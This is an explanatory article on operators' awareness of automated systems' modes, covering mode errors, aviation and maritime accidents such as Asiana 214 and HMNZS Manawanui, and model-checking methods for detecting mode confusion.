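# Human operators' awareness of an automated system's active mode and configuration

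## What modes, configurations and defaults are

An automated system, such as an autopilot, cruise control, infusion pump or software agent, does part of a job by itself while a person supervises it. Nearly all of these systems can work in several ways, and the person can act safely only if they know how the system is currently working and what it will do next. Researchers call this knowledge mode awareness. Much of the early research, in the 1980s and 1990s, dealt with text editors and airliner cockpits, and most of the vocabulary comes from that work.

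A mode is a state in which a system follows a particular set of rules, so the same input can have a different effect in another mode. In the text editor vi, an example used in a University of Alberta lecture, the "l" key moves the cursor one place to the right in command mode and types an l in insert mode. The number of modes grows because designers add functions faster than they add buttons. *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) describes a universal remote control with one set of keys for a television, a stereo, a video recorder and a cable box. A viewer presses "VCR" to start a film. When the telephone rings, she presses "mute", but nothing happens because mute is a television command and the remote is still in video mode. The buttons do not stay down and the remote has no display, so she has to remember which device she last selected.

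According to DePaul University's *Modes*, the interface designer Jef Raskin considered an interface modal for a given gesture if the response depends on the interface's current state and the user's attention is not on that state. A mode the user is paying attention to would then cause no trouble. Engineers still disagree about what "mode" means. In *The States and Modes debate*, Chambers (2026) complains that INCOSE, an international systems engineering body, distinguishes states from modes without a rigorous way to tell them apart.

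A system's configuration consists of all the modes, target values, options and software versions in force at a given moment. On a washing machine, these are the programme, temperature, spin speed and child lock. A default is the value or mode a system uses when nobody has chosen one. For example, a copier makes a single black-and-white copy unless someone selects something else. People can easily be unaware of a default because they didn't have to choose it. Someone who lives with a thermostat's factory setting of 20 degrees may never have known the value, but would have known it at least on the day they changed it to 17.

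An active mode controls the system now. A mode can also be armed, which means it will take over when its condition is met. For example, at midnight an alarm clock set for seven o'clock has its time display active and its alarm armed.

The operator is the person who supervises or controls a system while it runs, such as a pilot, a driver or a nurse using an infusion pump. The deployer is the organisation that sets up and runs a system that someone else made, such as an airline, a car-hire firm or a hospital. In aviation rules and at AI companies, "the operator" often means the deployer. This usage obscures an important difference, since a hospital's engineers may know a pump's settings very well while the nurse does not. In *Behind Human Error*, Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) make a related distinction between practitioners at the "sharp end" and the organisational processes and technology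 design at the "blunt end" that affect how those practitioners think and act. A hospital acts at the blunt end when it changes the dose limits on its pumps, and the nurse who uses those pumps is at the sharp end.

### Mode errors in simple devices

A mode error is an action that suits one mode but is carried out while the system is in another. Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, took the name from computerised text editors, which had separate modes for entering text and giving commands. People often typed text in command mode and commands in text mode. In one experimental editor, anyone who tried to insert the word "edit" while in command mode deleted the whole manuscript and then lost the means of restoring it. Norman examined roughly 1,000 slips, 200 of them from his own collection, and most of the mode errors he found involved computers. Mode errors also occur without computers,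 as when a man answered his ringing office telephone by bellowing "Come in" into the receiver.

In Norman's analysis, a person who makes a mode error forms a sensible intention and carries it out properly, but has misclassified the situation. He still counted mode errors as slips, which are errors in which people do something they did not intend. Woods and colleagues find that label awkward. They see a mode error as partly a failure to turn an intention into the right action and partly a misjudgement of the device's state. The disagreement matters in practice because more typing practice will not help someone who types accurately in the wrong mode.

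Text editors of this kind change mode only when the user does something, so a user who knew the rules and remembered every keystroke would always know the mode. A car's cruise control is only slightly more complicated, but in one case its mode can change without the driver doing anything.

### The cruise control

Degani was driving on a highway one rainy night, in traffic moving at about 40 miles per hour. He switched on the cruise control and pressed "set speed". When the rain stopped and the traffic sped up, he pressed the gas pedal and drove on at 60. By the time he reached his exit, about ten miles later, he had forgotten the cruise control, and this type of car had no indicator to remind him. The ramp ran downhill, then uphill into a curve and a busy intersection. He lifted his foot off the pedal to let the car slow down, but when its speed fell just below 40, the cruise control cut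 in. The car jolted forward, and he lost control of it as it sped into the intersection, which had no other cars in it at the time.

Andre and Degani divide control of the car's speed into five levels, each combining a machine state with a role for the driver.

| Level | Machine | Driver | How the car gets there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Controls the speed | Driver switches the system off |
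| 2 | On | Controls the speed | Driver switches the system on |
| 3 | On, speed stored | Controls the speed | Driver brakes while the system is engaged |
| 4 | On, speed stored, engaged | Overrides the system with the gas pedal | Driver presses the gas pedal at level 5 |
| 5 | On, speed stored, engaged, active | Idle | Driver presses "set speed" or "resume"; or, from level 4, the car's speed falls to the stored speed |

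Releasing the gas pedal has different effects at levels 2 and 4. At level 2, the car keeps slowing. At level 4, speed-holding is armed, so the car slows to the stored speed and the machine then holds that speed. The control switches are in the same position at both levels, so even a driver who understands the machine completely cannot tell from them which effect to expect. For this reason, Andre and Degani call the combined system of driver and car non-deterministic, although the machine itself follows fixed rules.

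To predict what would happen on the ramp, Degani had to remember that he had pressed "set speed" while driving at 40 and had neither braked nor switched the system off since. If he had touched the brake once during those ten miles, the system would have gone to level 3, and the car would have glided down the ramp as he planned.

The analysis rests on a strict requirement that an operator should be able to track the system's state from the display alone, without remembering past events. Most drivers may manage by using their memory, but memory is least reliable when they are tired and have been doing something else for a while, and Degani was bored and tired when he engaged the system. This is a single incident, described by the driver himself, in a car without an indicator, so it cannot show how often such incidents happen. However, the ambiguity between levels 2 and 4 is part of the design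 and would exist even if it had never misled a driver.

This story illustrates several terms that writers tend to confuse. A mental model is the operator's idea of how the system behaves. People who turn a thermostat up to 30 to heat a room faster have a wrong mental model, because they think the thermostat works like a tap. Degani's model of the cruise control may well have been correct, but he had mode confusion, a mismatch between the mode the operator believes is active and the one that is. A concertgoer who wrongly thinks her phone is on silent has the same problem. Mode confusion can last for miles without doing harm. Degani's led to a mode error when he lifted his foot, an action that suited manual driving but not the active mode. The jolt that followed was an automation surprise, in which the system does something its operator did not expect.

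Andre and Degani themselves call that last phrase "ill-defined yet commonly used". Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, apply it to what the system fails to do as well as what it does, so an aircraft that flies past the point where its descent should have begun counts.

### When the machine changes mode by itself

The driver directly triggers every transition in the cruise control except the step from level 4 to level 5. By the early 1990s, airliners had many more of these indirect transitions. Their flight management systems, computers that pilots can program to fly the aircraft from takeoff through landing, offered at least five methods of changing altitude alone. Wiener, in *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, described how this left pilots with less physical work but more planning, choosing between alternatives and monitoring.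 Engineers call this new role supervisory control, in which the person picks modes and targets and the machine does the steering.

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, argued that the old concept of mode error was too narrow for systems that can change mode without a direct command. An autopilot can change mode because the pilot pressed a button, because the aircraft reached an altitude programmed earlier, or because the system is keeping the aircraft out of an unsafe condition. A change that the operator did not directly ask for is called an uncommanded mode change. A laptop makes one when it switches to power-saving mode because its battery is low. Operators of such systems can't tell the current mode from their own inputs alone. They depend on mode annunciations, which are the texts, lights, sounds or touch signals by which a system reports its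 mode. Early systems could keep these in one place on the display, but later cockpits spread them over several places, each showing only some of the information.

Automated modes also change the kinds of error operators can make. Woods and colleagues point out that with older devices, the operator had to do something for an error to occur. An automated mode can carry out a long sequence of tasks without further commands, so an operator who has lost track of it can now also err by failing to step in.

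Sarter and Woods therefore define mode awareness as the ability to track and to anticipate what the automation does. They illustrate it with three questions that Earl Wiener, who had studied pilots of the new aircraft in Wiener (1989), described as the commonest on a highly automated flight deck: what is it doing, why is it doing that, and what will it do next? They added a fourth about how the crew had got into the mode at all, and it became the title of the published article, Sarter and Woods (1995), in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*

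The definition includes what the system will do next, and the cruise control shows why. At 60 miles per hour, Degani could have correctly described what the car was doing, since his own foot controlled the speed, but not what it would do once he lifted that foot. Anticipation also guides where people look. The aircraft's behaviour changes slowly for much of a flight, and Sarter and Woods do not expect pilots to watch the annunciations all the time. Pilots need to know when a change is due so that they can look at the right indication at the right moment, and in a simulator many of them did not.

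According to Woods and Sarter, crews mostly discover a misunderstanding when the aircraft behaves oddly, seldom from the displays. For instance, the aircraft may fly through the altitude at which it should have levelled off, and by then the crew may have little time to recover. Woods and Sarter find that surprises are most likely when a system acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the user's mental model has gaps, and the system gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do.

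Mode awareness is one part of what psychologists call situation awareness, a person's grasp of everything around them that is relevant to the task. A driver may know exactly which mode the cruise control is in and still miss a cyclist. The two overlap because what an armed mode will do depends on events outside the machine. Sarter and Woods see little value in searching for an agreed definition of situation awareness. They use the term as a label for several mental activities, including directing one's attention and keeping track of the influences on the machine. One way to measure situation awareness is to stop a flight simulator at a random moment, blank the displays and question the pilot. Sarter and Woods object that the pilot learns from the questions what is worth knowing. They prefer to build in events that an informed pilot would handle differently from an uninformed one, but admit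 that this method has a weakness, since it assumes that what people do directly reflects what they are aware of.

### Three ways of not knowing the mode

Degani's dashboard did not show him the mode. The remote control has the same defect. Norman later advised designers to keep the system's state clearly available to the user in an unambiguous form, and O'Reilly's *Well-known User-Interface Design Rules* reprints this advice.

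A display can show the active mode and still fail if nobody notices it. Most people who have accidentally typed half a sentence in capitals had a lit caps lock light in front of them. Woods and colleagues give a more serious example from the Apollo 13 mission, though it involves a pressure reading rather than a mode. The pressure in an oxygen tank rose from 996 to 1,008 pounds per square inch in one second, then dropped to 19 over the next three. A mission controller's screen showed these figures among 54 changing numbers, but the team took 54 minutes to realise that there had been an explosion. For modes, Sarter and Woods suggest signals that operators can hear or feel, since their eyes are often already busy.

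An operator can also look straight at an indication and misread it. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, whose core partly melted in 1979, the staff misinterpreted an unlit indicator light for a relief valve. As the University of Alberta lecture explains, the dark light meant that the valve had no power, not that it was closed, and the valve had in fact stuck open. A brighter light would not have helped, because the staff misunderstood what the light stood for. The remedies for this kind of error are better training or a simpler system. Sarter and Woods list fewer and simpler modes first, though they concede that customers' differing demands push designers the other way.

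Some cases fall between a failure to notice and a failure to understand. A few of the pilots Sarter and Woods tested could explain the active modes correctly after the simulated flight but had failed to use that knowledge during it. The researchers call such knowledge inert, and they want pilots to practise with the modes in realistic situations because teaching them more facts would not solve the problem.

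## How an automated system changes mode

An autopilot's mode can change because of a command, a target, a protection limit, a change to a different setting or an action by another crew member. The operator has to notice something different in each case. Many of the best-documented examples come from the Boeing 737-300, which Sarter and Woods studied. Its pilots select modes with buttons on a mode control panel, which also has knobs for setting speed, heading, altitude or vertical speed. They program longer stretches of flight through a separate keyboard. The mode annunciations appear on the attitude display in front of each pilot.

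### Direct commands

When a pilot presses a mode button, the new mode normally replaces the old one, and the pilot only has to check that it did. Sometimes pressing the button is not enough. The 737's approach mode, for example, follows two radio beams down to the runway. If a pilot engages it while the panel is still set to the current altitude, the aircraft will stay level because the autopilot keeps holding that altitude.

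Leaving the approach mode is harder. Once the aircraft has captured both beams, the pilot cannot leave the mode by pressing the approach button again or by selecting another mode such as altitude hold. The pilot must press the go-around buttons on the thrust levers, retune a radio, or switch off the autopilot and both flight directors, which are the bars on the display that show which way to steer. One pilot told Sarter and Woods that, during a final descent, air traffic control suddenly asked the crew to hold their altitude and turn 90 degrees left. The crew tried altitude hold and heading select, but neither engaged, so they eventually switched off all the automatic flight systems.

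### Targets reached

A mode can also change when the aircraft reaches a value that the pilot or the designer set earlier. The most familiar example is levelling off at a selected altitude. Similarly, the go-around mode, which supplies the thrust for an abandoned landing, becomes available when the aircraft descends below 2,000 feet with the autothrottle armed. The pilot has to expect these changes because nobody presses anything when they happen.

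An expected mode change may also fail to happen. A programmed descent starts at a computed point only if the pilot has already set a lower altitude on the mode control panel. If the pilot forgets, the aircraft flies past that point at its cruising altitude and slows down. The pilot then has to notice that the descent did not start, which is harder than noticing a new annunciation.

### The autothrottle during take-off

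The autothrottle moves the thrust levers automatically. During a 737-300's take-off, it goes through three states within seconds, and the pilot commands only one of the changes between them. The middle state, N1, has the same name as an engine speed that pilots use as a measure of thrust.

| When | Annunciation | What the autothrottle does | What happens if the pilot pulls the levers back |
|---|---|---|---|
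| Before the pilot presses the take-off buttons | ARM | Leaves the levers to the pilot, who starts moving them forward | They stay back |
| From then until 64 knots | N1 | Drives the levers to take-off thrust | They move forward again |
| From 64 knots | THR HOLD | Leaves the levers where they are | They stay back |

When a pilot decides to abort a take-off at 40 knots, the autothrottle is still in N1 mode, and its target is still take-off thrust. The obvious response is to pull the levers to idle, apply reverse thrust and brake. But pulling the levers back changes neither the mode nor the target, so the autothrottle pushes them forward again, and the engines speed up while the pilot is trying to stop. To prevent this, the pilot has to disconnect the autothrottle first or hold the levers back by hand. Only 4 of the 20 pilots whom Sarter and Woods questioned said at once that they had to disconnect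 it, and a pilot who doesn't expect the levers to move is unlikely to hold them back.

At 70 knots the same pull on the levers would work, because the autothrottle has gone into thrust hold and no longer moves them. A pilot who had only aborted take-offs above 64 knots would never have seen the levers come forward. The only warning of the difference is the short text in the lower left corner of the attitude display, which the pilot has to notice while steering down the runway.

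The thrust target is also easy to get wrong. Pilots can set a pointer on the engine display to the N1 value they have calculated, but the pointer is only for reference. The autothrottle sets the engines to the value calculated by the flight management computer, even if the pointer is set to a different one. The computer's value appears on a page of the keyboard unit.

### Protection limits

In vertical speed mode, the pilot sets a rate of climb, say 3,000 feet a minute, and the autopilot raises or lowers the nose to hold it. If the engines cannot sustain that rate, the aircraft keeps losing speed as it climbs. To stop this, the system switches to another mode, level change, when the airspeed leaves its permitted range. Level change raises or lowers the nose to hold the airspeed and lets the rate of climb vary. The 3,000 feet a minute setting no longer has any effect, and the rate of climb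 can change sharply although nobody has touched the controls. The same switch happens when a descent is too steep.

In a survey by Sarter and Woods, pilots gave 28 reports of being surprised by uncommanded mode changes, most often by this one. The protection is still worth having because an aircraft that keeps losing speed will eventually stall. The pilot's best cue is the airspeed, which starts to fall before the mode changes, but a pilot who has just set a rate of climb may well be watching that instead.

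### Side effects of another setting

A pilot can also change the mode while intending only to change a number. Sarter and Woods give the example of a crash at Bangalore in 1990, in which an airliner came down short of the runway. The aircraft had a mode called open descent, in which the engines go to idle, the autopilot controls speed with the nose, and the system ignores any altitude limits that the crew has programmed. Pilots could enter this mode in three ways:

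- by selecting a lower altitude and then pulling the altitude knob
- by pulling the speed knob while the aircraft was in a mode called expedite
- by selecting a lower altitude, without pulling anything, while the aircraft was levelling off at the previous one

According to Sarter and Woods, the pilot at Bangalore selected a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target, which the system counted as levelling off. With the engines at idle, the aircraft had to descend very fast to keep its speed. The crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact, too late to recover. To foresee the mode change, the pilot needed to know this rule and how close the aircraft was to the old target. Sarter and Woods infer that he knew neither the aircraft's phase nor its new mode, and suggest that he may not have checked the annunciations because he expected no change. This is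 plausible, but they inferred what he knew from what the aircraft did.

### Another crew member's action

Either of an airliner's two pilots can change the mode. During a simulated climb in level change mode, Sarter and Woods had the second pilot pull on the control column. This put the autopilot into control wheel steering, a mode that holds the vertical rate set by the column's position. The pilot flying could notice the change only by seeing his colleague's movement or the new annunciation. He then had to work out whether the aircraft would still level off at the altitude selected for the previous mode.

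Many systems accept commands from several people without the others' agreement, so one operator can change the mode without the others knowing. Crews can reduce this problem by calling out every mode they select, but the equipment doesn't require them to. Sarter and Woods expect the most trouble when two experienced operators have each developed their own way of using the system.

### Asiana flight 214

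On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 arriving from Seoul struck a sea wall just short of a runway at San Francisco. Three people died and 187 were injured, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Asiana pilots switched off system that might have averted crash* (2014). The official report is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014).

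The pilot flying wanted to descend faster to reach the correct path to the runway. He selected flight level change, a mode that takes the aircraft to the altitude set on the panel. That altitude was 3,000 feet, according to *Asiana 214*, an article in the aviation trade publication AIN. The aircraft was already lower, so the autopilot started a climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle. As the NTSB explains, this movement put the autothrottle into HOLD, a mode in which it does not control airspeed. The pilot then lowered the nose to descend more steeply. The engines stayed at idle, and the autothrottle would no longer add thrust if the aircraft became too slow.

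Captain Roger Cox, who chaired the operational factors group in the investigation, explains that Boeing designed HOLD so that pilots could change thrust temporarily by moving the levers, without the autothrottle overriding them. In older models, they had to disengage the autothrottle first. At San Francisco, the levers stayed back when the crew needed them to move forward, which is the reverse of the danger in an aborted 737 take-off, where they move forward when the pilot expects them to stay back.

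The system indicated the change to HOLD, but neither the two pilots at the controls nor the third pilot observing them noticed it. The word "HOLD" is also ambiguous, because the levers stay in position but the speed can fall. *Operational Factors*, a set of slides by NTSB investigators, records that the pilot flying had not called out his selection of flight level change. According to AIN, the pilot monitoring probably missed that selection because he was waiting for the aircraft to slow enough to extend the flaps further.

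The crew could then have undone the problem without knowing it. Asiana's procedure for a visual approach was to switch both flight directors off, after which the pilot monitoring could switch his own back on. If both had been off at the same moment, the autothrottle would have reset and controlled the airspeed again, but AIN reports that at least one was always on.

The crew's beliefs are less certain than the equipment's behavior. The Christian Science Monitor's *NTSB*, a news report on the Board's conclusions, describes confusion over whether the autothrottle was maintaining airspeed. GBH's *NTSB* (2014) reports the airline's argument that the pilot could reasonably have expected it to, and that Boeing should have designed it to keep the aircraft at a safe speed even after HOLD. The Board blamed the pilots for mismanaging the approach and failing to monitor their speed, but it also faulted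 the autothrottle's complexity and Boeing's training materials, which did not make clear when automatic speed control stops. These findings are compatible because checking the airspeed would have revealed the danger in any mode, but a pilot who trusts the autothrottle to hold the speed has less reason to check.

### HMNZS Manawanui

In the loss of the New Zealand navy ship HMNZS Manawanui, the steering mode did not change when the crew needed it to. The ship was surveying the seabed south of Upolu, Samoa, on 5 October 2024. It steered with two azimuth thrusters, propeller units that swivel to push the ship in any direction. An officer could steer manually ("in hand") or let the autopilot hold a heading.

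The New Zealand Defence Force's *Court of Inquiry HMNZS Manawanui* reconstructs the grounding from the ship's voyage recorder. The ship was under manual control for a turn at 18:04, in autopilot at 18:06, under manual control for another turn at 18:11, and back in autopilot at about 18:13, heading towards a reef. At 18:14:47 the officer in charge tried to turn right, but the thrusters did not respond because the autopilot was still engaged. He increased the angle and the power, then ordered full power astern. The thrusters still pushed the ship forwards, and it sped up from about 6 knots to 10.7, apparently because of the extra power. It first hit the reef at 18:17:59, a little over three minutes after the failed turn.

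The Court had to infer the mode from how the thrusters moved. Both thrusters respond in hand steering, but in autopilot the starboard thruster steers while the port one stays in line with the ship. The Court's timeline mentions no autopilot indicator on the bridge. The recorder shows a clear difference between the thruster angles the officer ordered and the actual angles, but the timeline does not establish whether anyone on the bridge was looking at that comparison. An alarm from the electronic chart started at 18:15:20, and nobody on the recording mentioned it.

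The crew believed that the thruster controls had failed, the head of the navy said in Samoa News' *Bombshell finding after $147million Manawanui sinking in Samoa*. The NZDF report found no evidence of a steering or control failure. Despite their mistake, the crew could have regained control by following the correct drill for a thruster failure, which begins with taking the ship out of autopilot. They did not do this until 18:27:40, nearly thirteen minutes after they first tried to turn. The thrusters then responded, but the ship was stuck on the reef. Seconds later the recorder picked up someone on the bridge saying, "it was in auto and I didn't realise".

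Braking disengages a car's cruise control, and on the Asiana aircraft, moving the thrust levers overrode the autothrottle. On Manawanui, however, the crew had to disengage the autopilot separately before the steering orders could take effect. An operator who moves from one kind of system to another cannot assume that manual input will override the automation.

All 75 people on board survived, and the ship sank the next day. Mode confusion was one of several causes, and the NZDF's *Final Court of Inquiry into HMNZS Manawanui grounding and sinking in Samoa* (2025) lists twelve further contributing factors. These included gaps in training. The officer in charge had not completed the required thruster courses, and the supervisor beside him lacked the ship-specific qualification.

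### The turn towards terrain at Cairns

An aircraft can do something unexpected while in the mode its pilots selected. An Alliance Airlines Embraer 190 did this after taking off from Cairns, Australia, on 24 July 2025. The findings of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Landing gear overspeed involving Embraer E190, VH-A2T* (2026) mainly concern the landing gear, which the crew forgot to raise and then retracted at too high a speed. The report does not find a mode problem.

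The departure route required an early left turn to avoid high ground, followed by a track of 030 degrees. The track's correct position depended on where the aircraft began its turn and how tightly it turned. The aircraft's avionics software, version load 25, could adjust the position of a later part of the route only until that part became active. On this flight the software appears to have fixed the track too early and too far to the right. The first officer, flying by hand, made a tighter turn and ended up left of the track.

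The flight director had begun showing a right turn before the first officer finished turning. He followed it briefly, then went back to the left turn that the departure required. When he engaged the autopilot in lateral navigation mode, it turned the aircraft right, towards the high ground, to reach the misplaced track. The captain noticed, and the first officer had switched the autopilot to heading mode with 030 degrees selected within twelve seconds of engaging it. The aircraft turned left again.

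The display and the autopilot therefore used the same wrongly placed track throughout. The crew had expected lateral navigation to follow the published route, and they could not have learned from the mode that it would not. The software version mattered more than the mode, because Alliance was then flying some Embraer 190s with load 25 and others with load 27, which keeps updating the path during a turn. Two aircraft of the same type, in the same mode and on the same departure, could thus fly different tracks. The ATSB found two earlier departures on which this aircraft's software had also placed the track too wide, and those crews had followed the flight director along the wider path. Alliance has since upgraded all its Embraer 190s to load 27.

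## Testing by computer whether the mode can be known

An operator who knows the manual well and reads the display carefully still cannot predict what a system will do next if its rules depend on something that appears in neither. The cruise control had this fault, and Andre and Degani found it by laying out its five levels by hand. An autopilot has far more combinations of modes and settings, so researchers use a computer to search for such faults. They write down the machine's rules and the operator's knowledge as two sets of states and transitions, and a program looks for points where the two no longer match.

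A description of this kind lists the states a machine can be in, the events that can happen, and the state each event leads to. It suits autopilots because they consist mostly of logical rules. *Pilot-Autopilot Interaction* (Degani and Heymann, 2000) puts logical statements at over 80 percent of the code in modern automatic flight control systems, with continuous equations making up the rest.

Degani, Heymann and colleagues (2000), in *Some Formal Aspects of Human-Automation Interaction*, compare the machine's behaviour, the task, the display and the user model. They build the user model, a formal description of the operator's knowledge of the machine, from manuals and training material. They then ask whether someone with only this display and this user model could always carry out the task.

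### A machine with five states

Their smallest example is a machine that starts in state 1 and offers the operator a single action. If condition C1 is true, the action takes the machine to state 2, and it then moves automatically to state 5. If C1 is false, the machine goes to state 3. It then continues to state 5, either directly or through state 4, depending on a second condition, C2.

What the operator needs to know depends on the task. If the task is just to reach state 5, the action always works, and a display of C1 and C2 would only add clutter. If the task is to reach state 5 by way of state 3, the action works only when C1 is false. The operator then has to know that C1 matters and see its current value before acting. C2 still makes no difference because the task has no requirement about state 4.

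An operator who knows about C1 but has no indicator for it can only guess, and needs a better display. A better display would not help an operator who has the indicator but never learned what C1 does. That operator needs training to connect the indicator with the machine's behaviour.

### Where an autopilot starts to level off

Degani and colleagues applied the method to the vertical modes of an airliner's autopilot, which they had mapped in a long series of simulator flights. The pilot can select hold altitude, vertical speed, or change level, which takes the aircraft to the altitude on the pilot's altitude dial. A further mode, capture, makes the gentle transition from a climb or descent to level flight. The pilot never selects capture; the autopilot enters it automatically when the aircraft nears the altitude on the dial.

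Capture has to start early because an aircraft cannot stop climbing at once. It starts when this equation becomes true:

altitude error + (rate × |rate|) / (2 × Nz × g) = 0

The altitude error is the current altitude minus the target, and the rate is how fast that error changes, which here is the rate of climb. The acceleration due to gravity is g, and Nz is the vertical acceleration during the level-off, as a fraction of g. The second term is the usual formula for stopping distance, v²/2a, for an object that starts at speed v and has a constant deceleration a. Multiplying the rate by its absolute value, instead of squaring it, keeps its sign, so the equation also works in a descent.

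Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, starts his own scenarios for an autopilot with such a capture mode from a climb at 2,000 feet a minute towards 27,000 feet. Degani and colleagues give no value for Nz, so this example assumes 0.05. The climb rate is 33.3 feet a second, and its square, 1,111, divided by 2 × 0.05 × 32.2, or 3.22, gives about 345 feet. Capture therefore starts at about 26,655 feet, and the level-off takes about 21 seconds. Because the formula squares the rate, a climb at 4,000 feet a minute would need four times the distance, and capture would start about 1,380 feet below the target altitude.

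### Turning the altitude dial during capture

Air traffic control may assign a new altitude at any point in a climb, and the pilot then sets it on a dial. In vertical speed mode, the aircraft will level off at the new altitude if that altitude is above it, but will keep climbing with no limit if the altitude is below it. The annunciation reads "vertical speed" in both cases, but the pilot can work out which applies by comparing the dial with the current altitude. According to Degani and colleagues, many pilots did not know this, and some were surprised when the aircraft failed to level off.

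During capture, the autopilot compares the new setting with the altitude at which capture started, instead of the aircraft's current altitude. If the aircraft in the example has reached 26,800 feet and is levelling off for 27,000, the autopilot therefore doesn't compare the new setting with 26,800 feet.

| New setting | Relative to the aircraft (26,800 feet) | Relative to the start of capture (26,655 feet) | Result |
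|---|---|---|---|
| 28,000 feet | Ahead | Ahead | Levels off at 28,000 feet |
| 26,700 feet | Behind | Ahead | Levels off at 26,700 feet |
| 26,600 feet | Behind | Behind | Climbs without limit |

A pilot who chooses 26,700 and one who chooses 26,600 see the same annunciation, and both turn the dial to a value below the aircraft's altitude. But one of them keeps the level-off and the other removes it, which pilots call "killing the capture". To predict the result, they would need to know the altitude at which capture started. No display on the aircraft keeps that altitude, though a mark on the altitude scale would be enough.

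The training manual makes this worse by stating that any setting behind the aircraft's current altitude cancels the capture. A pilot who had studied it would wrongly expect the aircraft to keep climbing past 26,700 feet.

At 2,000 feet a minute, this ambiguity affects a band of at most 345 feet, and a controller is unlikely to assign a new altitude so close to the old one. At 4,000 feet a minute, the band is deep enough to include an altitude 1,000 feet below the original target, which is a much more common instruction.

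Degani and colleagues support their analysis with a pilot's confidential report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. The crew was climbing to 27,000 feet and had just passed 26,500 when the controller told them to descend to 24,000. The autopilot was already in capture mode when the first officer set the dial to 24,000. This cancelled the level-off, and the aircraft kept climbing at about 300 feet a minute. Neither pilot noticed until the controller asked for their altitude. They were then at 28,500 feet, and at that rate the last 1,500 feet would have taken five minutes.

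This incident supports only part of the analysis. The new setting was below both the aircraft and the start of capture, so even the manual's incorrect rule gives the right prediction. The crew caused a mode change without noticing it, but they could have foreseen it from the information they had.

### Running the machine and the user model together

To find such faults systematically, Degani and colleagues combine the two descriptions into one. Each state of this composite model is a pair, made up of the state the machine is in and the state it should be in according to the user model. Whenever an event moves the machine, the user model moves too, as far as the operator can follow the event. There are three possibilities:

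- Observed events appear separately on the display and in the user model, so both descriptions move together.
- Masked events look alike to the operator. Turning the dial to a value ahead of the start of capture and turning it to a value behind are different events for the autopilot, but the user model has one event for both, "move the dial".
- Unobserved events move the machine while the user model stays where it is.

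The autopilot had five observed events and no unobserved ones. The other seven events were masked, in one group of five and one of two.

The analysts then look for two kinds of fault in the composite model. The user model is wrong if the machine can make a transition that has no counterpart in the user model. It is too coarse if the same pair of states and the same visible event can lead to two outcomes that the operator must tell apart to do the task. For the autopilot, the operator's task was to know at every moment whether the aircraft would eventually level off at the altitude on the dial.

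The user model built from the training manual failed in two cases. One was turning the dial during capture, and the other was moving the vertical speed wheel while the aircraft was holding an altitude with vertical speed mode armed. A person can find the first by thinking carefully about a single mode, but a search of the composite model covers every mode and event.

### The MD-88 that climbed through its altitude

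An aircraft can also climb without a limit when the pilot changes the rate of climb but not the target altitude. Everett Palmer of NASA's Ames Research Center documented such a case, one of five altitude deviations observed in a study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. Rushby (2002) retells it in detail in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*.

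On the MD-88, the pitch mode determines how the aircraft climbs. Besides vertical speed, the pilot can choose IAS (indicated airspeed) mode, which holds an airspeed. A separate function, altitude capture, limits the climb when armed. Near the target altitude, the autopilot switches to a pitch mode called ALT CAP, which levels the aircraft off and, despite its similar name, disarms altitude capture.

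The crew had levelled off at 2,100 feet after an abandoned approach, and the controller cleared them to climb to 5,000.

| Event | Pitch mode | Altitude capture |
|---|---|---|
| The captain sets 5,000 feet and a climb of about 2,000 feet a minute | Vertical speed | Armed |
| Passing 4,000 feet, he presses the IAS button | IAS | Armed |
| Three seconds later, the autopilot changes mode by itself | ALT CAP | Not armed |
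| A tenth of a second later, he turns the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet a minute | Vertical speed | Not armed |
| Passing 5,000 feet, he notices and presses the altitude hold button | Altitude hold | Not armed |

Altitude capture armed when the captain set 5,000 feet, and it disarmed when ALT CAP took over. He then turned the wheel, which replaced ALT CAP with a mode that had no altitude limit. As the aircraft went through 5,000 feet, he remarked, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," mistaking the cause. The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet while a voice warning sounded repeatedly.

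The display showed the change by blanking the window for armed modes. But the captain turned the wheel a tenth of a second later, too soon for anyone to have read the display first. He then had about 15 seconds before the aircraft reached 5,000 feet, and the blank window was the only sign of trouble during that time.

### Finding the same sequence with a model checker

Rushby wanted to know whether a program could find this surprise. He used model checking, in which a program tries every possible sequence of events until it has visited every state the system can reach or found one that breaks a stated condition. A pilot in a simulator can try only a small fraction of these sequences. Rushby's program was Murφ (pronounced "Murphy"), from Stanford University.

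Rushby described the autopilot with only two variables, the pitch mode and whether altitude capture was armed. Two events, "near" the target altitude and "arrived" at it, replaced actual altitudes. He represented the pilot's mental model as a single variable that recorded whether the pilot believed the climb had a limit. It switched on when the pilot armed altitude capture, and off when the pilot disarmed it or the aircraft arrived. The condition that should always hold was that the pilot believes the climb has a limit exactly when altitude capture is armed or the pitch mode is ALT CAP.

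Murφ took 0.24 seconds to produce a sequence that broke the condition. In this sequence, which matches what the captain had done, the pilot arms altitude capture, the aircraft nears the target, and the pilot selects vertical speed.

Rushby, Crow and Palmer (1999), in *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions*, explain the cause with diagrams. The pilot's mental model has one state in which a capture is active, while the autopilot has two, one with altitude capture armed and one in ALT CAP. Selecting vertical speed leaves the limit in place when capture is armed but removes it in ALT CAP. The same action under the same belief can therefore have two different outcomes, which is the kind of ambiguity that Degani and colleagues look for.

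Rushby next used the program to test repairs. Leveson and Palmer, who had examined the same case by hand, had proposed keeping altitude capture armed until the aircraft is in altitude hold.

1. With this change, Murφ found a new mismatch. If the pilot presses altitude hold during the climb, the autopilot disarms altitude capture, but in the mental model it is still armed.
2. Rushby then let altitude hold suspend altitude capture without disarming it. Murφ found that a pilot who presses the capture button a second time during ALT CAP will believe the limit is gone, although the aircraft still levels off.
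3. Finally he made the button have no effect during ALT CAP. Murφ checked all seven reachable states and found no mismatch.

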